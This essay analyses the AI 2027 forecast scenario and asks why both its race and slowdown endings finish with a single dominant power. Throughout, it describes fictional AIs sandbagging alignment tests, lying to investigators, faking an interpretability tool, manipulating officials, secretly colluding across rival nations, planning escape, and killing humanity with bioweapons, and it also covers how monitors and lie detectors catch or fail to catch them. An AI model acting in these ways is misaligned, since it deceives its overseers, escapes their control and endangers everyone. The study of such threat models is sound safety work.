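# Who ends up in control in AI 2027's race and slowdown endings

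## What is AI 2027, and where do its two endings part?

*AI 2027* is a forecast, written as a story, of the arrival of superhuman artificial intelligence. Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean published it on 3 April 2025. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent, from mid-2025 to October 2027, when the story splits into two endings. In the "race" ending, OpenBrain keeps using an AI that its own researchers suspect of working against them, and in 2030 an AI kills almost everyone. In the "slowdown" ending, the company takes the suspect AI out of service and builds one it can trust, and by about 2030 the United States dominates a world government. The outcomes are very different for the people living through them, but both leave one dominant power where there had been two.

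### Who wrote it, and how

Kokotajlo worked at OpenAI until mid-2024. According to *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, he then founded the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, to write the promised sequel to his 2021 scenario, "What 2026 Looks Like". Lifland is a competitive forecaster, Larsen had founded an advocacy group called the Center for AI Policy, and Dean was studying computer science at Harvard. Those four wrote the content, and Alexander rewrote it in livelier prose.

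The group cites Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario as evidence of forecasting skill. More than a year before ChatGPT, he predicted $100 million training runs, sweeping controls on chip exports and models that reason in written steps, though the group admits he also got many things wrong. That is a good record on technology and trade policy over a few years, but it is weak evidence of how well he can predict bargaining between superhuman AIs, which both endings depend on.

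The AI Futures Project wrote the scenario one period at a time, starting from the present and repeatedly asking what would happen next until the story reached an end. It then threw the draft away and started over, many times. War games, run as tabletop exercises, informed the drafts. The web edition of *AI 2027* reports about 25 of these exercises and feedback from more than 100 people. The project's team page gives a looser figure of more than a dozen exercises with hundreds of participants.

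AI 2027 becomes more speculative as its story goes on. Up to the end of 2026, it mostly extends existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. During 2027, AIs begin to speed up AI research itself, and the scenario's stated uncertainty is that progress that year could plausibly be up to five times slower or faster than depicted. By October 2027, it guesses at the strategy of systems more capable than the best humans in most fields, a task it compares to predicting the moves of a far stronger chess player. It still gives specifics because its writers thought they would learn much less from an abstract claim that a clever machine would find some way to win.

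This choice makes most individual details improbable. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland recalled giving perhaps a 10% or 20% chance to the particular goals that the story assigns to its AIs. In November 2025 the AI Futures Project added a note that the year in the title had been its single most likely year for artificial general intelligence at the time of publication, and that its median estimates were somewhat later.

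### The status of the two endings

The authors wrote the race ending first because it seemed to them the most plausible continuation. They then returned to the branching point and asked what would most likely lead to humans remaining in control. On an early page, the AI Futures Project describes the pair as a "very tentative best-guess", informed by what tends to happen in its exercises.

AI 2027's slowdown ending was planned in advance to leave humans in charge. AI 2027 gives no sign that the number of powers was also decided in advance, yet both endings finish with a single power. That is some evidence that the shared premises favor one power. I would not give it much weight, because the two endings are not independent tests. The same people wrote both, from the same starting point and with the same exercises behind them.

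Kokotajlo and colleagues don't recommend either ending. They reject many of the choices their characters make in both, although they think slowing down in October 2027 is better than racing. They concede that the slowdown ending rests on optimistic technical assumptions, and describe it as a best guess at how people might "muddle through" with luck, hard technical work and the right people winning power struggles. They think Anthropic and OpenAI seem to be aiming for something like it. Their group, the AI Futures Project, later published its recommendation to American policymakers in a separate scenario, "AI 2040: Plan A".

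### The story up to October 2027

OpenBrain stands in for whichever American company leads in AI, with its domestic competitors three to nine months behind. It focuses on building AIs that are good at AI research. AI 2027 measures the benefit with a progress multiplier, which is how many times faster algorithms improve with AI help than without it. Agent-1 gives OpenBrain a multiplier of 1.5 in early 2026. Agent-2 raises it to 3 in January 2027, and Agent-4, which arrives that September, raises it to about 50. Because each model helps build the next, a lead of a few months becomes much more important.

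China starts behind and is short of advanced chips. In mid-2026 its leadership commits to the AI race and begins to merge the country's AI research into one collective under DeepCent, with a huge new datacentre beside the Tianwan nuclear power plant. Chinese intelligence expects to get only one chance to steal a complete OpenBrain model, and decides to wait for a better one than Agent-1.

In February 2027 China steals Agent-2's weights, the file of numbers that makes up the trained model. Using an insider's credentials, the thieves copy the file in fragments from 25 servers in under two hours. The US President retaliates with cyberattacks on DeepCent, but they do little damage because China has cut the company's main site off from outside networks. DeepCent now has a model close to the frontier but too few chips to keep pace, and by the autumn it is about two months behind.

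By August both governments believe that small differences in AI may soon decide military power. Washington asks the Pentagon for a plan to strike Chinese datacentres. Hawks in Beijing urge action against Taiwan, where most American AI chips come from. China also has reason to want an arms control treaty, since it expects to lose the race, but its approaches to American diplomats fail.

Meanwhile, OpenBrain is losing control of its own AIs. The company trains its models to follow a Spec, a written document of goals, rules and principles (OpenAI has a real document of this kind, and Anthropic's equivalent is a constitution). A model is aligned if it has the goals its developers intended, which in the story means that it thinks and acts as the Spec requires in all circumstances. A misaligned model may still obey the Spec nearly all the time, for instance because obedience helps it achieve a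 different goal. Good behaviour therefore does not prove that a model is aligned, and OpenBrain's researchers cannot yet determine a model's goals by examining its internal workings.

In AI 2027, the models become misaligned gradually. Agent-2 is mostly aligned but tends to flatter. Agent-3 is honest only where its trainers can check, though it does not plot against them as Agent-4 later does. Agent-4's training mostly rewarded success at hard tasks, and outside a narrow range the trainers could not tell an honest answer from one that only looked honest. As a result, Agent-4 wants to keep doing research and gaining influence, and it treats the Spec much as a chief executive might treat annoying regulations. It does not need to escape, because OpenBrain has given it the job of designing the next model, Agent-5, and it plans to make Agent-5 loyal to Agent-4.

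Agent-4 comes under suspicion when Agent-3, which is assigned to test it, finds that adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 improves their performance on some alignment tasks. Noise should make a system worse, so Agent-4 had probably been putting effort into doing those tasks badly. Probes of its internal activity also keep detecting thoughts of deception and AI takeover, sometimes during unrelated work, but the probes give false alarms and nobody has proof. The safety team writes a memo asking the company to stop using Agent-4 and have Agent-3 design a more transparent system. The argument against this is that a pause could let DeepCent, and so China, take the lead.

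In October a whistleblower gives the memo to the *New York Times*. The public is angry, Congress issues subpoenas, and foreign governments demand a pause. The White House, which also worries that OpenBrain has become too powerful, sets up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and government officials to run the company. The committee has to decide what to do about Agent-4.

In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 inside the company, after quick fixes that remove the warning signs but not the problem. In the slowdown ending, it votes 6–4 to slow down and reassess, because of public pressure and its own fears. Two members switching sides would turn either ending into the other. At that moment, the vote changes only how OpenBrain handles its own AI. In both branches, Agent-4 is misaligned and OpenBrain's Chinese rival, DeepCent, is equally close behind.

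### What counts as one power

Both endings finish under single control, a condition the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a singleton. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and it has effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory.

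The definition is broad enough to cover a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or a superintelligent machine that nobody could stop. Bostrom even includes a moral code, provided that it spreads everywhere and its followers can monitor and enforce it well enough to coordinate the whole world. He also imagines a machine that stays almost invisible in daily life and only enforces a few background conditions, such as security. A treaty order is a singleton if its enforcement is so strong that no signatory can break the treaty or leave, even if the signatories keep their own flags and parliaments and still quarrel. An ordinary arms treaty doesn't qualify, because each side can still leave.

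This matters most for the slowdown ending, in which the United States and China sign a treaty and both survive for a time as states. Bostrom's test is whether anyone remains who could defy the highest authority, so two governments don't necessarily count as two powers.

Bostrom thinks singletons could be good, bad or neutral. A good one could end arms races that separate states cannot stop by themselves, but a bad one would ruin a whole civilisation, because no outside power would be left to compete with it, intervene or take in refugees.

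The alternative to a singleton is a multipolar outcome, a lasting state in which several independent powers remain and none can overrule the others. This excludes a stand-off that is about to resolve, such as the one in each of AI 2027's endings. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder dominate everyone else. The holder can become a singleton by using its technology to stop others from catching up, but it might decline to use its advantage. Bostrom also describes singletons that form by broad agreement.

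These are the main names in the two endings:

| Name | What it is | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| OpenBrain | Leading American AI company | Both endings |
| DeepCent | Company at the centre of China's merged AI project | Both endings |
| Oversight Committee | Company leaders and US officials who govern OpenBrain's AIs | Both endings |
| Agent-4 | OpenBrain's misaligned superhuman AI researcher | Both; OpenBrain shuts it down in the slowdown ending |
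| Agent-5 | Successor that Agent-4 designs to serve Agent-4 | Race ending |
| Safer-1 to Safer-4 | OpenBrain's replacement models; the first is misaligned but readable, the later ones are aligned | Slowdown ending |
| DeepCent-2 | Misaligned Chinese AI that negotiates with its American counterpart | Both endings |
| Consensus-1 | AI that the two sides design together | Both; it replaces its makers in the race ending and enforces a treaty in the slowdown ending |

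Both endings begin with two rival powers, each with an AI capable enough to frighten the other, and end with only one power. This happens whether the leading American AI is misaligned or aligned, so the committee's vote cannot fully explain it. Which of the scenario's premises remove the second power?

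## How does the race ending get from two rival AIs to one?

Control changes three times in the race ending. Humans lose control of the AIs in their own countries, the American and Chinese AIs agree to work together against humans, and one new AI replaces them both. Only the replacement, in 2029, reduces the number of powers from two to one, and it happens at least a year after humans have lost control.

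### Agent-5 wins control in America

After the committee's vote, Agent-4 goes back to designing its successor, more carefully than before. It has to build a more capable AI that keeps its maker's goals, which OpenBrain has failed to do. Agent-4 has 300,000 copies working on this at about 60 times human speed, compared with roughly ten human alignment researchers. It can do most of the work openly, because research into aligning Agent-5 to Agent-4 looks much like research into aligning it to the Spec. When weaker AIs flag suspicious passages and the humans ask about them, Agent-4 tells the humans that the subject is too complicated.

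Training has left Agent-4 with a mix of drives, such as doing research, learning and impressing its evaluators, and it cannot yet tell which of them it would keep on reflection. It postpones that question and gives Agent-5 a single goal, to make the world safe for Agent-4. This involves gathering power and resources and removing threats, so that Agent-4's copies can together grow in whatever way they later choose. Any rival AI strong enough to threaten Agent-4 is a problem under this goal, whatever the rival wants.

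In November 2027, Agent-4 works out how its own network functions and rewrites much of it as readable, though very long, computer code, creating Agent-5. OpenBrain soon has 400,000 copies of Agent-5 running inside the company with a shared memory. Older models still monitor Agent-5, but Agent-4 is colluding with it, and Agent-5 has designed much of the monitoring system. Agent-2, which does most of the monitoring, is far too weak for the job.

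In a long online response to the scenario, Gatlen doubts that Agent-4 would build its replacement so readily, because an AI that cares about its own goals should fear a misaligned successor just as humans do. Gatlen's intuitive estimates are a 7.4% chance that Agent-4 could align Agent-5 well enough within a month, and a 21.3% chance that Agent-4 would believe it had. If it didn't believe so, it might quietly slow the work down, and Gatlen thinks a delay of three months or more would then be somewhat more likely than not. The scenario partly addresses this worry. Its Agent-4 holds back on research that would lead to its own replacement, and it can build copies of itself into a successor, which humans cannot do.

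Even so, a three-month delay could use up the whole American lead, since DeepCent is three months behind in November 2027, and leave the two AIs nearly equal. It would also give OpenBrain's safety team more time. Gatlen expects competition to force Agent-4 to go ahead eventually, so the objection is mainly to the story's timing.

Once deployed, Agent-5 tries to win the Oversight Committee's trust. It hides anything alarming and supplies reassuring evidence, including a fake tool for reading an AI's thoughts. The tool gives correct results in every test case but then falsely reports that the model's thoughts are harmless. Agent-5 also offers the committee profitable products, better-run power plants and a decisive victory over China, and the committee gives it more autonomy. Kokotajlo and colleagues think Agent-5 would still win over the committee with only the political skill of a typical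 corporate lobbyist, because the members had already decided that things were probably fine and nothing bad had happened since.

China is desperate for a pause. The General Secretary understands that a sufficiently advanced American AI could bring down his government, and Chinese safety researchers have frightened him with evidence of misalignment. He offers unprecedented concessions. Most of the American public supports talks, but OpenBrain's leaders ask the President, "Why stop when we are winning?", and he agrees. In "AI 2040: Plan A", the two countries do make a deal. Rodriguez and Cox summarise it in a podcast post as a verified ban on runaway intelligence explosions, which delays superintelligence until 2040.

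By December, members of Congress, cabinet officials and military leaders are consulting Agent-5, many of them for hours a day. It slants its advice and brokers favours among them. Kokotajlo and colleagues call this probably the last month in which humans had any plausible chance of controlling their future. Nobody announces a transfer of power, and in mid-2028 Agent-5 still needs permission for major decisions. But officials almost always accept its recommendations, and it completely controls OpenBrain's computing power. Lifland similarly told AXRP that in the later stages humans might technically have to approve things without having much power over them.

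### Why Agent-5 doesn't seize power at once

Agent-5 could plausibly launch a coup in December 2027, but it holds back because humans could probably still switch it off. They have nuclear weapons and a lead in physical capabilities, and a failed coup might let them stop Agent-5 permanently. Agent-5 wants the resources of space, and waiting a few years to start collecting them would lose only a tiny fraction of what it could eventually reach.

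AI 2027 makes this argument only in words, but it can be written as an inequality. Suppose an early coup fails with probability *p*, the slow route fails with probability *q*, and waiting loses Agent-5 a fraction *d* of everything it could ever obtain. The slow route is better when (1 − *q*)(1 − *d*) > 1 − *p*, or roughly when *p* − *q* > *d* if all three are small. If waiting lost a millionth of the total, lowering the risk of failure by one percentage point would be worth ten thousand times the loss from delay.

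This depends on Agent-5 being patient. An AI that cared mostly about the next few months would give *d* a much higher value and might gamble. Waiting also has to reduce the risk of failure. In the story it does, because officials trust Agent-5 more with each month that passes without a disaster, but with a successful investigation or a stronger rival, waiting would raise the risk.

Another reason the AIs are "not in a rush", Lifland told AXRP, is that they want to be sure they can survive without people. In 2028 the robot economy still depends on supplies from the human economy, so even an AI that could kill everyone then would be reckless to do it.

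### The two AIs collude

In early 2028, DeepCent-2 is only mildly superhuman and well behind Agent-5. It still understands what Agent-5 is up to, because it would do the same in Agent-5's place. Their goals differ somewhat, but they prefer a bargain to a fight and agree to support each other's interests against the humans.

An arms race begins straight after the agreement. Agent-5 tells the American military that China is using DeepCent's models to build drones, hypersonic missiles and the means for a nuclear first strike. The Chinese AIs give Beijing the same warning about the United States. Each side arms in response, which helps make the other side's warning true. Kokotajlo and colleagues don't state that the AIs planned this together.

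American commanders overcome their reluctance to take humans out of military decisions. Both countries set up special economic zones, where an AI acts as central planner and ordinary regulations do not apply. By the end of 2028, these zones are producing a million new robots a month. Agent-5 waited in December 2027 mainly because humans had the physical advantage, and the governments are now handing that advantage over to defend themselves from each other.

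### One AI replaces both

In the published text, the two governments agree to stop racing in 2029, though Lifland placed the deal in 2028 when he retold the story on AXRP. The AIs propose the central term, that a successor called Consensus-1 will replace them both. They design the new model and its hardware together. Officially, they program it to want America, China and everyone else to flourish. International monitors watch as the United States replaces every chip that runs Agent-5, and China does something similar.

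The monitors can confirm that Agent-5 and DeepCent-2 are gone, but not what goals their replacement, Consensus-1, has. The deal is a real compromise, but between the two AIs rather than the two governments. Consensus-1 inherits the distorted goals of both AIs and "has no rival".

Consensus-1 then waits to consolidate more power. Disease and poverty mostly disappear, and alignment looks solved to most people. By early 2030 factories have filled the economic zones and large parts of the ocean, and Consensus-1 easily gets permission to expand into areas where people live. After about three months it finds the remaining humans too much of an obstacle. In mid-2030 it releases a dozen biological weapons that spread quietly through major cities, then triggers them with a chemical spray. Most people die within hours, and drones kill the few survivors.

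Lifland said on AXRP that the bioweapon was one specific mechanism the team chose, and that he considered the takeover "overdetermined" once everybody was deferring to misaligned AIs that ran everything. That is a reason to expect humans to lose even if many details change, but a much weaker reason to expect a single winner, because two misaligned AIs could have taken power from humans and then failed to merge.

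### When two powers become one

The table shows who has the final say in each country at each stage. "Powers" here means parties that could still defy everyone else, which is Bostrom's test.

| Time | United States | China | Powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2027 | Human leaders | Human leaders | 2 |
| Mid-2028 | Agent-5, with officials still signing | DeepCent-2 is gaining influence; the date of takeover is unclear | 2 |
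| 2029, before the replacement | Agent-5 | DeepCent-2 | 2 |
| Late 2029 | Consensus-1 | Consensus-1 | 1 |
| After mid-2030 | Consensus-1; almost all humans dead | Consensus-1; almost all humans dead | 1 |

The two AIs are already conspiring in early 2028, but they remain separate powers. Each still has its own computers and growing influence over its own country's weapons, and each could break the agreement. AI 2027 explains the 2029 deal by saying that the AIs compromise because they don't want to have to fight each other, which implies that a fight was still possible. That changes when a single AI replaces them both, because neither is left to break the agreement.

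The killing of humans in 2030 does not change the number of competing powers. Consensus-1 already ruled over them, and by late 2029 they had no means of resisting it.

Counting AIs this way treats hundreds of thousands of copies as one party. Kokotajlo does the same in Rodriguez's *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027*, a podcast interview. He reasons that if one to five companies each run up to three leading AIs, with a million copies of each, about ten minds get to decide almost everything. *AI 2027* supports the assumption for Agent-4 by describing its copies as much more alike than the members of any human organisation, with far fewer factions.

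It is harder to accept that Agent-5 stays united. Its copies think about 200 times faster than people, so by mid-2028 they have lived through about a century of subjective time. Kokotajlo and colleagues note that in that time institutions could rise and fall inside the collective, and new ideologies could form and spread. Yet Agent-5 enters the negotiations with a single position and its original purpose. If its copies had split, or if Consensus-1's copies split later, there could have been more than one power after the merger. The race ending therefore requires the winning AI to stay united as well as to have no outside rival.

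### Whose goals Consensus-1 carries

On the American side, Consensus-1 serves Agent-5's interests, and Agent-5 exists to serve Agent-4. By 2035 the Earth is therefore covered in laboratories, datacentres and particle colliders doing impressive research. Engineered human-like creatures sit in offices and approve of everything, which satisfies a leftover drive from Agent-4's training.

Kokotajlo and colleagues are much vaguer about the Chinese side. They describe DeepCent-2's goals only as misaligned and somewhat different from Agent-5's. In one note they name Consensus-1's parents as Agent-5 and DeepCent's equivalent. In another they mention a Chinese counterpart of Agent-4, whose goals also have a place in the final outcome. It is unclear whether DeepCent-2 bargains for itself or, as Agent-5 does for Agent-4, for an earlier model. They also don't give DeepCent-2's share of the resources.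 They left the details out because they "didn't seem important".

The details of the deal between the two AIs don't change the number of powers. One AI that gives China's side half its resources is as much a singleton as one that gives it a hundredth. The details matter more for what happens to people. *AI Goals Forecast* (Kokotajlo, 2025) lists many goals that Agent-3, the much less capable model before Agent-4, might acquire. It might follow its written rules or a distorted version of them, pursue high scores in training, or value things that were useful during training, such as knowledge and power. It might also have a mixture of such goals. In the scenario, Agent-4 roughly values what was useful during training. If DeepCent-2 had kept even a distorted concern for human welfare and bargained for it, Consensus-1 might have had a reason to leave some people alive.

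Blending the goals could also go wrong. Gatlen points out that an AI's values are spread through its whole network and may be very hard to extract. He estimates a 90.1% chance that Agent-5 would need over a year to copy its own values with more than 99% accuracy. The story has between one and two years from the AIs' agreement to their replacement, so the estimate doesn't rule the merger out. But a rushed or inaccurate blend would give Consensus-1 goals that neither original AI intended, and neither would still exist to correct them.

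The biggest gap in the story is how China's leaders lose control. AI 2027 describes Agent-5's rise in detail, including a compliant committee and a President who thinks he is winning. But China's General Secretary already fears misaligned AI in November 2027, and a few months later Chinese AIs are persuading his country to arm. The scenario doesn't explain how they overcame his fear. The most likely reason is competition with America, since he had offered to stop and Washington had refused.

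## How does the slowdown ending get to a world led by the United States?

In the slowdown ending, the United States wins because China's AI betrays China. The two governments have several chances to settle their rivalry between December 2027 and June 2028 but take none of them. In July 2028 their AIs make their own deal, and about two years later the Chinese government falls. The race ending, by contrast, leaves it unclear how China's leaders lose control of their AI.

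### OpenBrain catches Agent-4

After the committee's vote, OpenBrain keeps Agent-4 running for the time being, but in October 2027 it locks the memory bank that half a million copies of Agent-4 share. The copies could previously pass thoughts to one another directly. Now they have to send messages in English over Slack, an office chat program, where weaker AIs can read everything.

This makes lying much harder. Agent-4 has already told many lies, and its copies now have to invent new ones to cover for the old ones, with little chance to coordinate their stories. The alignment team collects the lies and uses them to train a lie detector. OpenBrain had lie detectors before, but they gave so many false alarms that the company ignored them.

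OpenBrain also brings in several dozen outside researchers, increasing its alignment expertise about fivefold. The researchers isolate saved versions of Agent-4 from one week earlier, two weeks earlier and so on, and ask each one the same questions about its research. Every copy falls back on the simplest story, that the work is too complicated for humans to understand. But the researchers know the field and keep asking about details, and the copies begin to contradict each other because they can't coordinate their answers.

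The team discovers that Agent-4 has mostly worked out how to read the inner workings of neural networks, and was hiding this so that it could make the next model loyal to itself. The discovery finally convinces OpenBrain's leaders to shut it down. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Alexander lists how AIs communicate as a pivotal issue and notes that they stop reasoning in English in the race ending.

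All this requires Agent-4 to wait quietly while humans build a case against it. *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025), written by one author for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of superhuman AI, argues that it wouldn't wait. Agent-4 would know that the committee might shut it down, not least because it could have read *AI 2027*. It would therefore escape from its datacentre as a precaution and prepare systems that would activate if anyone shut it down. The author thinks countries such as India, Russia and Saudi Arabia would happily host it in exchange for its help.

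This is a serious objection. Agent-4 has no need to escape while OpenBrain lets it design its successor, but a careful planner would prepare for losing that permission. Agent-4 also runs the company's cybersecurity, which would make it easier to leave unnoticed. An escaped Agent-4 with a foreign host could become a third power, and a deal between the American and Chinese AIs would then leave out a rival. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) returns to this point with a new scenario that branches from the slowdown ending at Agent-4's shutdown.

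### OpenBrain loses its lead and recovers it

Agent-4 could speed up AI research about 70 times by the time OpenBrain shut it down. Its replacement, Safer-1, can speed it up only 20 times. Safer-1 is still misaligned, but it reasons in English that people can follow, so they would quickly notice any serious plotting. Research now moves too fast for humans to do alone, so the team uses Agent-4 to help train Safer-1. A hostile AI therefore helps shape the model from which the later Safer models descend, and OpenBrain relies on Safer-1's readable reasoning to reveal any sabotage.

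By December 2027 DeepCent has caught up with OpenBrain. The President has merged OpenBrain's main American rivals into OpenBrain, giving it five times DeepCent's computing power. AIs now do all the AI research in both countries, so brilliant human researchers can no longer make up for a shortage of chips. China fears that the American lead will soon be impossible to close. It wants both sides to slow down, and considers going to war if the United States refuses.

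Diplomats discuss a complete pause, a single international research project and a regulator modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Both countries have already been working on ways to verify compliance, such as chips that report what they are running. Kokotajlo and colleagues describe the main obstacle as political, because neither government wants to look like it is giving in. The talks produce nothing, and the United States tightens its export controls and requires location tracking in chips.

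Besides the political obstacles, neither government is convinced that technical checks can guarantee the other's honesty, although their engineers are more hopeful. The treaty that succeeds seven months later also depends on technical checks, but by then both governments have superhuman AI advisers assuring them that the checks will work, and one of those advisers is lying to its own government about what the treaty is for.

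In January 2028 OpenBrain finishes Safer-2, which is aligned and roughly as capable as Agent-4 was in October. DeepCent knows what happened with Agent-4 and suspects that its own model, DeepCent-1, has the same problem. OpenBrain used up its lead to fix the problem, but DeepCent has no lead, so it needs a method that works quickly and barely reduces performance. Hundreds of experts claim to have one, and the science is too immature to settle which of them are right. China's leaders give in to wishful thinking and order DeepCent to adopt such a method. The company picks one that everyone present thinks will probably work, and it fails.

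### The President turns down a deal

By February 2028 OpenBrain is ahead again. Safer-3 speeds up AI research by a factor of 200, compared with 150 for DeepCent-1. American cyberattacks are slowing Chinese progress by 40%, up from about 25% in December. OpenBrain's chief executive checks most of his decisions with Safer-3, and the President asks it about foreign policy.

Safer-3 describes three strategies when asked for one. The United States could hold its AIs back, but China would then gain an overwhelming advantage. The United States could race until it was strong enough to crush China by force or bring it down from within, but China might see this coming and start a war, possibly a nuclear one. Or the two countries could make a deal that gave each most of what it wanted. Safer-3 also thinks humans could still lose control of its successors, and that it could reduce this risk if it had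 more freedom to go slowly.

The President chooses to race, under the slogan "We win, they lose". The hope is that China won't fight, and that if it does, the two sides can make a deal before the war becomes nuclear. He makes a similar decision in the race ending, where he sees no reason to stop while America is winning, but there a dishonest AI is gaining influence over his government. In the slowdown ending, he takes the risk even though his AI adviser is honest and explains the danger.

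DeepCent-1 makes similar arguments to China's leaders. Both countries open special economic zones and begin converting factories to build robots, many of them for war. OpenBrain expects US output to reach a million robots a month by mid-year.

Safer-4 arrives in April. It is a superintelligence, far better than the best humans in every field, and almost half a million copies of it work on AI research at 40 times human speed. It appears aligned in tests, but AIs wrote most of the tests and most of the argument that it is safe. If Safer-4 is misaligned, the alignment team will have no way of knowing until it is too late. The slowdown has lasted only a few months, and some team members beg for more time, but OpenBrain refuses because DeepCent is close behind.

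### Beijing rejects the warning

American and Chinese leaders hold a summit in June 2028. Safer-4 advises some of the Americans through earpieces, and the Chinese delegates have laptops connected to their new model, DeepCent-2. The AIs steer both sides through the humans, who do the talking.

Safer-4 strongly suspects that DeepCent-2 is only pretending to be aligned. American diplomats tell China this and offer to prove it if they can examine the model's weights. China's leaders suspect a trick and decline. The Americans then offer tests designed by Safer-4 that China can run in its own datacentres. China has older models build and run them, and the results indicate that DeepCent-2 is aligned. When the Americans ask how long DeepCent-2 has been in charge of security in those datacentres, the discussion makes no progress.

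China's refusal to share the weights was reasonable, because sharing them would have given its most important military asset to a rival that was trying to defeat it. Trusting the tests was a bigger mistake, since DeepCent-2 could have tampered with them.

OpenBrain had been in a similar position the previous autumn, when Agent-4 ran its cybersecurity, and escaped by isolating old copies and questioning them. AI 2027 doesn't show anyone in Beijing trying this. An attempt might have come too late anyway, because DeepCent-2 is superhuman at persuasion, the military already depends on it, and it has produced a lot of convincing evidence that it deserves trust.

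The MIRI author doubts, though not firmly, that national leaders would take misalignment very seriously. In the author's view, leaders are used to leading people, so they would ask for better oversight when they needed an AI with a different kind of mind. This describes China's leaders in June 2028 well, but it fits the American side poorly, since the committee gives up a lead over China to replace a suspect AI.

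### The deal of July 2028

While the official talks continue, DeepCent-2 makes Safer-4 an offer without its own government's knowledge. It admits that it is completely misaligned, but in a way it could easily deny if Beijing found out. For example, it might put hints and euphemisms in its public writing that Safer-4 would understand. Humans would have to rely on Safer-4 to explain what they meant, and Beijing doesn't trust Safer-4.

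DeepCent-2 wants to collect power, computing capacity and certain kinds of information, similar to the kinds that helped it solve tasks during training. Ideally it would pursue interesting research forever and gradually colonise the stars for resources. It doesn't care about China at all and considers the Chinese population an annoying obstacle. It would betray them for little in return, and it asks what Safer-4 will offer.

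Safer-4 replies that its alignment training succeeded. It says the Americans it serves are not yet ambitious enough to ask for the future it is bargaining for, but that one day it will help them fill the universe with utopian colonies of Americans and their allies.

The two AIs quickly agree on how to divide space. Safer-4 and the United States are stronger, so Safer-4 gets property rights to most of the resources there and DeepCent-2 gets the rest. AI 2027 gives no exact shares, and describes the process as more like a game theory calculation than an ordinary negotiation.

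On Earth, Safer-4 can do almost anything it wants. If it wants to overthrow China's government and install an American puppet state, DeepCent-2 will agree in return for a few extra percent of the resources. Both AIs benefit from this trade because they value Earth differently. Earth is a tiny part of what DeepCent-2 could eventually use, but Americans live there and China is their main rival.

Neither AI trusts the other, so they agree to design a new AI together, Consensus-1, whose overriding duty will be to enforce their terms. They also write a second treaty, which the scenario calls a "decoy", to show the public. It gives both countries practically everything they want, and Consensus-1 will appear to exist to enforce it.

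| | Decoy treaty | Real deal |
|---|---|---|
| Parties | The American and Chinese governments | Safer-4 and DeepCent-2 |
| Main terms | Peace, on terms that both governments like | Most of space for Safer-4 and the rest for DeepCent-2 |
| Power on Earth | Both governments expect to stay in place | Safer-4 has a free hand |
| China's government | Believes the treaty protects it | Safer-4 may overthrow it, for an extra payment in space |
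| Enforcer | Consensus-1 | Consensus-1 |
| Who knows the terms | The White House, Beijing and the public | The two AIs and the White House |

Safer-4 reports the whole discussion accurately to the White House, while DeepCent-2 tells Beijing only about the decoy. So from July 2028 the American government knows that DeepCent-2 has confessed to being misaligned and will let China's government fall in return for something. The United States still signs a peace treaty with China's government.

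Kokotajlo and colleagues conclude that the White House probably couldn't still have convinced Beijing of the truth, even by having American officials repeat the warning under an AI lie detector. China wouldn't have trusted an American lie detector, and DeepCent-2 might have sabotaged a Chinese one. The White House also had little reason to try once it had seen the terms, which gave it victory over China without a war.

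### The humans approve a deal they did not make

The two countries' AIs negotiate this agreement after human leaders have been unable to reach one. Diplomats fail in December, the American President rejects a compromise in February, and the June summit ends in an argument about whether DeepCent-2 is honest. Both governments approve the AIs' treaty in July, although only one of them knows what it is agreeing to. Their own reasons for accepting it include public support for a deal and unease about how fast everything is changing.

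The AI Futures Project recommends that governments do this work themselves and much earlier, as in "AI 2040: Plan A". According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group wants all the major powers to join the agreement.

The MIRI author thinks the slowdown ending overestimates people's ability to coordinate. If one country stopped and went back to older models, its rival would overtake it. If both countries paused, people who wanted to go faster would take models abroad and start again there, and both governments would probably cheat in secret. The author considers only the race ending realistic and thinks the slowdown ending needs several "wildly optimistic miracles". The AI Futures Project itself found the slowdown ending harder to write than the race ending.

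The criticism is weaker for relations between the two countries than for politics inside the United States. In the story, the American and Chinese governments never agree on a pause, and OpenBrain loses its lead when it goes back to a weaker model. But rival American companies, government officials and both political parties keep working together through an election year. The MIRI author expects Donald Trump to try to run for a third term and the resulting conflict to end this cooperation. If the cooperation ended before July 2028, Safer-4 might have a much weaker bargaining position.

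### The fall of China's government

In August 2028 chip factories begin producing the treaty-compliant chips that will run Consensus-1. The two countries replace their old chips at the same pace, so that neither can gain by backing out. By October the new chips are a significant minority of the total. Robots and factories continue to multiply, but the arms build-up has slowed. The treaty and the calmer summer help the Vice President, who was trailing badly in the presidential race in March, and he wins easily in November.

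China's government stays in power for more than a year. Then, around 2030, large pro-democracy protests break out across the country, and the government's own AI systems sabotage its efforts to suppress them. Party leaders conclude that DeepCent-2 must have betrayed them. The protests grow into a bloodless, drone-assisted coup, which the AIs on both sides had been planning for years, and democratic elections follow.

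AI 2027 doesn't specify which AI disrupts the crackdown. DeepCent-2 made the bargain, but under the treaty the new chips were supposed to replace it with Consensus-1. Consensus-1 would also have had a reason to disrupt the crackdown, because its duty was to enforce the actual bargain, including the terms on China. If Consensus-1 did disrupt it, Beijing had installed the AI that overthrew it, believing the AI would keep the peace.

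China is the weaker state throughout 2028, but the United States never defeats it in a war. In February, DeepCent-1 still speeds up research three-quarters as much as Safer-3 does, and China also has nuclear weapons and a growing robot army. Safer-4 has to offer China's side something because of this strength. But DeepCent-2, China's AI, negotiates the deal and takes a share of space for itself. China's government gets a promise of peace that DeepCent-2 has agreed to let the Americans break.

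Ordinary Chinese people do much better than their government. They get elections. By 2029, many diseases have cures and poverty is disappearing, even in developing countries. Kokotajlo and colleagues expect the long-run outcome to be very positive for most people, compared with what they expected in 2025.

Similar upheavals follow in other countries, and most remaining international conflicts fade or end in America's favour. The scenario covers this in only a few sentences. It is unclear, for instance, how Russia comes to accept the new order, although it has nuclear weapons and had hinted at "strategic countermeasures" in February 2028. European leaders had called for their own AI effort that year, but they were too far behind for it to matter.

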